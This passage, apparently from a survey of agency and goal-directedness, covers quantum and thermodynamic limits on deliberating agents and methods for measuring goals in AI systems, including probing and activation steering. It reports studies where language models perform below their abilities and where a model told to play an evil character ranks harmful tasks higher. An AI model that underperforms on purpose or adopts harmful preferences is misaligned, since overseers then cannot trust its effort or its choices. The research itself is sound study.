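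The trouble starts when the unknown state is a superposition with a² = 3/4 and b² = 1/4. Leaving the qubit alone gives the agent a 3/4 chance of finding it in |0⟩, and flipping it gives a 1/4 chance, so it should leave it alone. But the test qubits are now in a superposition of all four results. The squared amplitudes are 9/16 for |01⟩, 1/16 for |10⟩ and 3/16 each for the ties |00⟩ and |11⟩. By linearity, the circuit does something different to the third qubit in each part of the superposition. In one of Adlam and colleagues' circuits, a tie leads to an equal superposition of the two actions, which for this state succeeds half the time on average. The overall chance of success is

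(9/16 × 3/4) + (1/16 × 1/4) + (6/16 × 1/2) = 0.625

An agent that always left the qubit alone, without deliberating, would have done better, with 0.75. The third qubit also ends up entangled with the tests, so the agent has not applied either action outright.

A cleverer rule for ties would not solve the problem for every state. Let the two actions produce the states u₁ = a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and u₂ = c|0⟩ + d|1⟩. Any linear circuit that responds correctly to |01⟩ and |10⟩ must produce

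ad|01⟩u₁ + bc|10⟩u₂ + acT + bdT′

where T and T′ are whatever it does in the two kinds of tie. If u₁ is closer to the goal, the third qubit should end up in u₁ and nothing else, but the term bc|10⟩u₂ puts some of it in u₂. Adlam and colleagues show that T and T′ can compensate for this only in special cases, such as b = 0 or c = 0.

The proof rules out a perfect selector, but it is weaker evidence against a reliable one because it gives the agent only one test qubit per action, even though the surroundings contain as many as it wants. Suppose the agent tests each action on ten qubits and compares how many end in |0⟩, with every step still linear. In the example above, the squared amplitudes of the parts in which the better action wins now add up to 0.986 instead of 0.5625. With the same rule for ties, the chance of success rises to about 0.746, close to the maximum of 0.75. The agent would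 need more tests to distinguish actions that are nearly as good as each other, but choosing the wrong one of those would make little difference. Adlam and colleagues could reply that the result is still a mixture of actions and not a single choice. Requiring a single choice seems stricter than their own condition, which is only that an agent can reliably perform the best action. The shortage of copies is therefore a more serious obstacle than linearity.

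### Working with imperfect copies

An agent that has only one qubit can make approximate copies. Physicists measure the quality of a copy by its fidelity, the probability that it would pass a test for being in the original state. If we want M equally good copies of a completely unknown qubit, the best possible fidelity is

(2M + 1) / (3M)

The fidelity of each copy is 5/6 for two copies, 7/9 for three and 0.7 for ten, and it falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. A state picked at random has an average fidelity of 1/2, so keeping the original and using a random state as the second copy would give an average of 3/4 across the pair, not far below 5/6. The agent's models become less accurate as it considers more actions, because it needs more copies.

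Adlam and colleagues tried four circuits on 26 states spread evenly over the range of possible states. The circuit that chooses between leaving a state alone and flipping it reached the target with an average fidelity of 2/3. Doing nothing would average 1/2, and a perfect selector would average about 0.74 on the same states. A simpler circuit that tested only the flip did equally well, so testing both actions did not improve the result.

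Surprisingly, each circuit did about as well with approximate copies as with perfect ones. The approximate copies are entangled with one another, and the circuits use those correlations. Because of this entanglement, Adlam and colleagues deny that such a circuit is deliberating over separate world-models. They leave open whether someone could design a better circuit.

### How decoherence makes copying possible

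These difficulties disappear if the agent knows the preferred basis of its surroundings, meaning the set of states in which systems can normally be found. It can then copy those states as often as it likes, and if its actions turn basis states into other basis states, the tests always give a clear result. The argument therefore applies only where there is no preferred basis.

Everyday objects have a preferred basis because of a process called decoherence. Light and air bounce off a bus at its stop differently than they would if it were half a mile away. If the bus were in a superposition of the two positions, it would almost immediately become entangled with the light and air around it. Anyone who looked at the bus alone would then find no trace of the superposition. To recover it, they would have to reverse what had happened to the light and air as well. Definite positions survive these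 interactions. Physicists call states that survive in this way pointer states, and many observers can copy the information about which one a system is in without disturbing it.

Ghose (2026), in *What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution?*, makes a similar argument about heredity, which also depends on copying stable records. He stresses that decoherence selects a basis but not an outcome, so the bus and its surroundings may still be in one large superposition. Physicists disagree about whether only one branch of it is real. Agents are possible either way, because even if every branch is real, each contains records that an agent can copy. Adlam and colleagues accept that agents can exist in these branches.

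The restriction has little effect on familiar candidates for agency, such as computers and thermostats, because their memory already has a preferred basis. It does affect theories that place deliberation in an undisturbed quantum state of the brain, since they have to explain how the brain copies the information it deliberates with.

Quantum memory could still be useful to an agent with ordinary inputs and outputs. In *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality*, Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026) construct environments that a world-model can reproduce exactly with a single qutrit, a quantum system with three distinguishable states. In these environments, every classical model with finite memory fails along some possible course of events. Either it rates two actions as almost equal when one is clearly better, or it recommends a worse action at least half the time.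 An agent using the qutrit still couldn't clone it partway through to try two actions from the same point. It could prepare a second qutrit from a full record of what had happened so far, but that record would keep growing.

### An agent that places bets

Engineers can also supply a preferred basis without relying on decoherence. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, built several small agents as circuits that evolve coherently, and ran them on an IBM quantum computer. The most elaborate is the Betting Agent, which plays a short game:

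1. It records whether a qubit is in |0⟩ or |1⟩ by applying the copying operation from the no-cloning proof to a blank memory qubit.
2. It sets its stake according to this record. The bet pays 1 if a later reading of the same qubit is 1, and the rules forbid any stake below the chance of winning.
3. The circuit rotates the qubit by a known angle, so that the later reading is 1 with probability 3/4 if the first was 1, and 1/4 if the first was 0.
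4. It records the second reading, and the circuit pays out any winnings.

The best policy is to stake the minimum (3/4 after a 1 and 1/4 after a 0), which breaks even on average. An agent that always stakes 3/4 wins half the time and so loses 1/4 per game on average. On the real machine, the Betting Agent chose the right stake in 98.7% of runs after a 1 and 91.8% after a 0. Judged by the recorded second readings, the Betting Agent lost 0.03 per game, while an agent that always staked 3/4 lost 0.27.

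To test whether everything had stayed coherent, Laux and Cavalcanti began with a qubit entangled with a partner. In about half the runs, they reversed everything the agent had done, including its memory and its bet, and then measured the original qubit. They combined the correlations with the partner into a score that can exceed 0 only if the entanglement survives well enough. An ideal circuit would score 0.828, and the Betting Agent's circuit scored 0.306, with a standard error of 0.012. So the agent had stored a result and acted on it in a process the experimenters could still largely undo.

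This doesn't contradict the no-cloning argument. When the qubit is in a superposition, the agent's memory becomes entangled with it instead of holding a second copy. The gates fix the basis of the agent's record, and the bet is about a reading in that same basis. The Betting Agent also doesn't deliberate. Laux and Cavalcanti worked out the policy beforehand, and the circuit calculates no probabilities or utilities while it runs. The agent is closer to the stored answers of Section 7 than to a planner, so it fails Adlam and colleagues' requirement to evaluate alternatives with a world-model.

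The experiment does count against their side remark that an agent in a purely quantum system could not use a record held through entanglement to deliberate or act. The Betting Agent acts on such a record, and it can do so because its task requires only one property of the qubit, not a copy of its whole state.

A coherent circuit could also deliberate. According to Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, we can rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of reversible steps if it keeps a copy of its input. A quantum computer can carry out reversible steps in a fixed basis, so in principle it could run a complete planner without decoherence. Adlam and colleagues accept that a circuit with a preferred basis can meet all three of their conditions, but they call this the classical limit. The claim in their title therefore holds for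 systems without a preferred basis, but not for every system that stays coherent.

### What it costs to clear a memory

A reversible planner has to keep its input and often much of its working, including the options it rejected. An agent with limited memory eventually has to clear some of this away. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that clearing a memory has a minimum physical cost. Erasure takes a memory that could be in either of two states and leaves it in one. The laws of physics are reversible (Section 2), so the difference between the two states cannot simply vanish. It has to pass into the surroundings, usually as heat. Erasing one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 releases at least

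kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Maxwell's demon from Section 2 ends with three bits in its memory after sorting three molecules, so wiping them costs at least 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Erasing a memory can take less energy if its contents are partly predictable. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) gives a general version of the bound, in which the minimum energy depends on how much the operation reduces uncertainty. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten contains only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so erasing it can take as little as 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

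An agent can compare two options reversibly, so the comparison need not dissipate any energy. The agent must dissipate energy when it discards the comparison and keeps only the winner. Bennett adds that the same is true when two branches of a program merge. For example, if a commuter ends up in the same state after walking as after taking the bus, a bit is lost unless something else records which it was.

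Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, argues that choosing unpredictably among N options creates log₂ N bits of new information about the visible world, which requires an increase in entropy. His example is a hot object that occasionally passes heat to one of N colder ones. The object "chooses" which one to warm, and can do so only while their temperatures differ from its own. This is choice in a very weak sense, since the object has no reason to warm one rather than another. Rovelli excludes choices settled by known rules, such as a chess computer's moves. Planners of the kind described in Section 7 mostly choose this way, so their unavoidable entropy increase comes from clearing the memory.

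The Landauer minimum is tiny. If the robot in Section 7 used 100 bits for each of the 7,776 continuations it considers and then erased them, the minimum would be about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, a blowfly uses around 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules on a single bit of visual information, more than 20 times the robot's total. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy use of modern computers at a billion times the bound. The most efficient example is protein assembly in cells, which Kempes and colleagues estimate takes only about ten times the theoretical minimum. In practice, any animal or machine with enough energy to run has enough to meet the Landauer minimum for its decisions.

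A better model also doesn't always give an agent a thermodynamic advantage. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) studied agents that extract energy from surroundings they can also change in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*. They found that the agents that extract the most energy are generally not the ones that predict best, because an efficient agent also has to forget.

The bound does rule out an agent with finite memory that keeps recording unpredictable events forever and cannot get rid of entropy. This gives a reason for a lasting physical agent to need a supply of energy or some other source of order. The behaviour of Lenia's creatures, discussed in Section 2, did not provide such a reason. But the requirement isn't specific to goals, since the same minimum per bit applies to a security camera that records over last week's footage.

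## Testing real systems for goals

Every deterministic policy is optimal for some goal (Section 4), so a useful test has to measure how much better a goal explains a system's behaviour than some alternative does.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis gives the system's response to each input directly, while an agent hypothesis gives a goal, from which we work out what the system would do. Orseau and colleagues assign each kind a prior probability of one half, divided among the particular devices or goals. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to the behaviour we observe, and Bayes' rule combines these with the priors to give the probability that the system is an agent.

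For example, suppose a robot passes ten junctions that all look alike, turns left or right at each, and ends up at an apple. As an agent, it might want the apple or one of three other objects, each with a prior of 1/4, and it takes the best turn with probability 0.9. As a device, it might turn left with probability 0.9, turn right with probability 0.9, or toss a coin, each with a prior of 1/3. If the shortest route to the apple has five left turns and five right turns, and the robot takes it, the agent hypothesis gives its turns a probability of

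1/4 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.087

This ignores the small chance that a robot looking for something else took the same turns. The three devices together give

1/3 × (2 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ + 0.5¹⁰) = 0.00033

The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 0.087 / (0.087 + 0.00033), or about 0.996.

Suppose instead that the shortest route is ten left turns. The probability of the robot taking this route is still 0.087 if it is an agent, but is now 1/3 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.116 if it is a left-turning device, so the probability that it is an agent drops to 0.43. The robot reaches the apple without a mistake in both mazes. Its success in the first is hard to explain without mentioning the apple, but a tendency to turn left could explain its success in the second.

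The hypothesis that a device stores the ten turns as a list predicts the first route as well as the agent hypothesis does. But there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and if they share the prior equally, each gets too little of it to be as probable as the agent hypothesis. The same reasoning assigns a low prior to any goal that someone has made up to fit a policy.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated object in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the object wants one of the balloons but sometimes makes a wrong move. Under the device hypotheses, each move depends on the last one and on whatever is directly in front of the object. The table shows −ln of the probability that each kind of hypothesis gives to the object's whole path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

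| What the object does | Device | Agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Nearly 0 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon counts as an agent's because the balloon is so hard to reach that few devices would get there. In another run, the object set off towards one balloon and then changed course for a different one. Modelling the object as an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than modelling it as a device, with scores of 92.14 and 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals occasionally, its score fell to 30.30. Allowing switches answers the objection in Section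 1 that persistence is a poor test because people drop one goal for another.

The answer can depend heavily on the priors. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally simple. By contrast, they point out that the move-proposing network in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but describing its reactions would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is a short description.

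If we allow every possible computer program as a device, some devices will contain a planner and a goal, so the device description of an agent is just the agent description with the planner written out. Whether we classify a system as an agent then depends partly on how much we penalize the device description for including that planner. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalizing devices for computing time, but they note that agents would then get to plan without a penalty and everything might look like an agent, so they suggest a handicap for agents to compensate. They call the result a subjective probability, which seems right. The test is still informative when one description is far better than the other under any sensible prior, as with the object running in circles.

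### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, measures how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than chance does, instead of comparing the goal with devices. We first choose a utility function and decide which of the system's variables count as decisions. For each level of expected utility the system could achieve, we find the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. We then find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual decisions, and subtract the score for random guessing from that policy's score. The difference is the system's maximum entropy goal-directedness.

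Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and getting it is worth +1 and missing it −1. The policies in question all have the form "go towards the cheese with probability p". If the mouse actually goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has p = 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

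Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always turns left also scores 0, since it finds the cheese only half the time. Its behaviour is easy to predict, but knowing about the cheese doesn't help predict it.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because we can predict its behaviour perfectly by assuming it wants to avoid the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

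For a single decision, each of the policies gives an action a the probability

exp(β × E[U | a]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | a′])

where E[U | a] is the expected utility of the action, the sum covers all the available actions a′, and β measures how strongly the system favours better actions. With β = ln 2, the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Doubling all the utilities makes no difference to the score, because halving β cancels it out.

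The formula also shows why a system scores zero for a utility it can't affect. If we test whether the mouse is trying to make the sun shine, turning left and turning right have the same expected utility because neither affects the sun. Each action then gets a probability of one half whatever β is, which is no better than guessing, so the mouse scores zero however it behaves.

When we don't know the utility function, we can try a whole family of them and take the highest score. If the family includes utilities for the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the problem from Section 4. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by allowing only utilities for other variables, such as where the mouse ends up.

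A thermostat that always switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm does very well on this measure. It scores 0.69 per decision for the goal of keeping the room near the set point. The same thermostat scores zero in a building where the neighbour's heating determines the temperature. A high score therefore shows that a goal predicts what a system does, not that the system has a world-model or compares its options.

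Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. For ten choices between two options, it is 6.9. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do (Section 3), might distinguish real goals from those that just happen to fit a system's behavior in familiar conditions.

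### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Rajcic and Søgaard, presents problem cases for this measure. In the first, there is no cheese in the grid, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any mouse could. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. In the second, a cheese-craving stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so random behaviour is again optimal. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

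The measure already gives all three cases a score of zero. The missing cheese and the inescapable black hole are like the sunshine case, since every move has the same expected utility. The stone has only one option, so random guessing predicts it perfectly and assuming a goal can't improve the prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the result about utilities a system can't affect may cover the stone, but they think whether it covers the black hole depends on how we formalise the case. We could draw a causal arrow from the mouse's move to the outcome, but the expected utilities would still be equal, so the score would still be zero.

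They add that zero is the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. That is true but not a problem, because none of that behaviour counts as goal-directed at all. A mouse searching an empty grid may still want cheese, like Scheffler's cat waiting at an empty hole. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by treating the score as evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. We could learn more by testing the mouse in a grid that contains cheese.

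Their objection about how finely to describe a goal, which Section 3 applied to Scheffler's cat, is harder to answer. In one of their examples, a mouse searching for cheese is aware only of looking for something yellow. If all the cheese in the experiment is yellow and nothing else is, wanting cheese and wanting something yellow predict the same behaviour, so they get the same score.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that the measure can even give a higher score to a goal that is too narrow than to the true one. They calculated the best policy for crossing a windy grid to a goal next to a cliff, and then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell as the goal got larger, because more policies could reach it and success was weaker evidence that a policy was pursuing it. When they searched across utility functions, the highest score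 they found stayed high. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal covering only those squares predicted the policy better than the true one did. Blocking those squares would show that the other goal squares would do just as well.

The measure similarly has trouble telling means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. For example, a mouse that can get fed only by reaching the cheese must score at least as high for reaching the cheese as for being fed. If the mouse wants the cheese only as food, we can't tell that from the scores alone.

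Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that respond to each other. If mouse b sees mouse a walk away from the cheese, b has to decide whether a is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and a may be reasoning about b in turn. Finding the best policy for both at once quickly becomes impractical. This is less of a problem for the definition, because we can hold b's policy fixed, treat b as part of a's environment, and calculate a's score as before.

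Whether a formal model fits a system can be an objective matter once we have chosen the decisions and outcomes to consider. Anyone who then does the calculation for the mouse gets 0.19, and cheese does predict its behaviour better than sunshine. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. Since we choose which outcomes to compare, their argument is a reason not to give a system one overall score for goal-directedness, but it doesn't refute the claim that one goal predicts the system's behaviour better than another. They recommend watching systems in realistic simulations for features such as persistence, which requires similar choices, since an observer has to decide what the system is persisting in.

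### Ability and willingness

A system may do badly because it is not trying or because it is not able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two in language models, AI systems that generate text and can act by writing commands. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

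Suppose a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can from five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Towers of two randomly picked blocks average 15 cm, and towers of the two tallest average 17.5 cm. Suppose also that the model's errors in measuring blocks would limit it to an average of 17 cm even at full effort. It could then improve on random picking by 2 cm. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, it improves by 1.5 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The half centimetre lost to measurement errors does not lower the score.

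Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. They asked a model only to find the height of one block, using a tool whose readings had a random error of about 10%, and recorded the errors in its estimates. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the whole task by a builder who made errors of that size and always chose the blocks that seemed tallest. Their other tasks were planning two towers of nearly equal height, and building them while the environment sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

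In spring 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that involved measuring blocks and building towers, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, didn't, and built poor towers. GPT-4o could build a given set of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The length of the text did not explain these shortfalls.

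Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below what its abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, and on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell.

These results are good evidence that success and effort are different things, but the method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. A model that was equally careless on the small tasks and the full task would score 1. Everitt and colleagues also measured only the pursuit of the goal in the instructions. Training may have taught the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short, and stopping after one measurement could serve either goal well.

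### Reading beliefs from inside a language model

Actions that look like failures may be sensible given what a system believes, so it would help to know its beliefs independently of its actions. Arghal and colleagues tried to identify the beliefs of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and it was given the full grid as text. They used six wall densities, ten grids for each combination of size and density, and ten runs on each grid.

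The model made more wrong moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

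To look for beliefs, the researchers used probes, small programs trained to recover a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes. Their best probe used activations from just before the model began writing out its reasoning. Given a square's coordinates, it correctly identified the square as a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's own position about 70% of the time. Its guesses for the goal and the model's position were on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids.

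On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map that the probe recovered. Of the moves that were not optimal in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the recovered map, much as the robot in Section 3 was right to turn left if the apple was where it remembered. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some matches would occur by chance, since one or two of the four moves are often optimal on any map. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid, slightly more than on the recovered map, so the probe's map is at best a rough version of whatever the model uses.

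Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 42% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about moves several steps ahead.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubted that goals leave any readable trace. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and found that probes couldn't identify a network's task from its connection weights. But the weights determine what a network does, so running it on a few examples would reveal the task. Their result shows only that a goal may be hard to find in raw weights, which doesn't mean it leaves no trace there. Probing activations is easier because they reflect what a network computes in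 a particular situation.

However, a probe can find information that a model never uses. Arghal and colleagues replaced a model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's choice only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed this up by testing the same model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. Using values inferred from the model's choices, they measured how much value it lost by not taking the action that was best according to its own decoded beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. But the probes recovered the model's position less accurately after reasoning, so more accurate beliefs about the grid did not seem to explain the better choices. In three cases, the model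 correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then moved that way anyway.

We should be careful with the figures for lost value, because the inferred values predicted the model's actions poorly. They correctly predicted its actions in 29% of new cases before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. A large gap before reasoning could mean that the model failed to act on its beliefs, or that the researchers misjudged what it valued.

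Their interventions give clearer results. Okcu and colleagues found a place in the network where a probe could measure how settled the model was on a choice. Pushing the activations there in the direction associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 words or word fragments of the reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence to the written reasoning that said the model's second choice was correct was far more effective. The model switched every time when its confidence in its first choice was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that confidence was at least 95%. They don't conclude that the model makes no use of what the probe measured, since other edits might have worked.

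### Changing a goal from the inside

An edit that reliably changes behaviour may not have changed a goal. Suppose a robot is fetching an apple from the left-hand table, and we alter something inside it that makes it go right instead. If we changed its action, it will go right whatever it is fetching. If we changed its memory of where the apple is, it will still go left for a banana that it remembers on the left. If we changed its goal from the apple to the banana, it will go to wherever it remembers the banana. One changed movement is consistent with all three, so it takes a few more trials to tell them apart.

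*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. The network had learned by trial and error to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, were right in 82% of cases, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese.

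Eleven sets of activations at one stage of the network tracked the position of the cheese. Raising a single one of these activations, out of 32,768 at that stage, often made the network head for the corresponding part of the maze. Copying all 11 sets from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the most likely move at a key junction in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Moving the actual cheese had more effect than any edit, so the network must also have tracked it in other ways.

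Mini and colleagues say these activations represent a goal, but the activations seem closer to a belief about where the cheese is. The network responded to the edited place as if it contained cheese, though it sometimes didn't go there, just as it sometimes didn't go to real cheese. The experiment shows that the network used this information to choose its moves, but it does not identify anything inside the network that made cheese worth reaching. Anything that did might be spread across the connections that turn the cheese's position into a move.

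Plans can also be edited. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network with no built-in planner that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Probes recovered plans from the network's activations, and changing those plans changed its behaviour. It also played better when it had extra time to compute, which a table of stored answers would not do. The network has the planning structure that the conjecture in Section 7 predicts, but one example isn't enough to tell how common that structure is.

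Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) come closer to editing a preference in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave a language model, Gemma-3-27B, many pairs of tasks and let it choose which to do. They calculated a utility for each task from these choices, then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87. They then pushed the activations for one task in the probe's direction of higher utility, and those for the other task in the opposite direction. The model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which way they pushed. Pushing in a random direction had no effect.

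To check whether the probe had only learned which topics the model likes, Gilg and colleagues told the model to play an evil character. The probe's scores for harmful tasks went from 4.52 points below those for harmless tasks to 1.15 points above. The ranking from a comparison probe that used only the meaning of the text did not reverse. These results are strong evidence for an internal ranking that changes with the model's preferences and affects its choices. However, the experiment tested only which of the offered tasks the model chose, not whether it would keep pursuing a task it had been steered towards when it met obstacles. It also leaves open whether the preferences belong to the model or to the character it is playing.

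An edit meant to change a system's goal can easily change only its actions. *ManipScope* (2026), a set of tests for robots that handle objects, replaced a robot controller's internal forecast with one from a different run. The planned movements changed, but the robot showed no sign of adopting the other run's goal. Only two comparisons had clearly different target objects, and in those the movements favoured the new target slightly less than before. Even a successful edit may not reveal how a system normally works. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that different edits can have the same effect on behaviour, so a successful edit need not recreate a state the model ordinarily uses.

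Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, changed how good or bad an option seemed to a model without changing the text it was given. Each model wrote short passages about visiting two invented places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had it process the same text again, and during the passages about one zone they pushed its activations in a direction they had derived from descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant states. They stopped pushing before asking it to choose a zone, so only the stored results of the earlier processing differed. This reliably shifted the choice in five of the seven models, and a stronger push had a larger effect. In the one model they followed through its training, the effect was almost absent at first and emerged mainly during training on preferred and rejected answers.

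Berg and Kaiser also gave that model a way to switch off a change to its own activations without telling it what the change was. The model removed unpleasant changes more often than random ones, and more often when they were stronger, but it did not tend to give itself pleasant ones. This behaviour looks more like pursuing a goal than choosing between two names does, because the model acts to end a state.

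It is less clear whether the zone experiment changed what the models wanted. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and the edit also changed the models' predictions about which zone a third person would choose. The edit may therefore have made the models believe that a zone was a good place for anyone, and they then acted on that belief. Researchers could test this by asking the models to choose for someone who dislikes whatever most people enjoy. If the edit changed a belief about the zone, the models should steer that person away from it.
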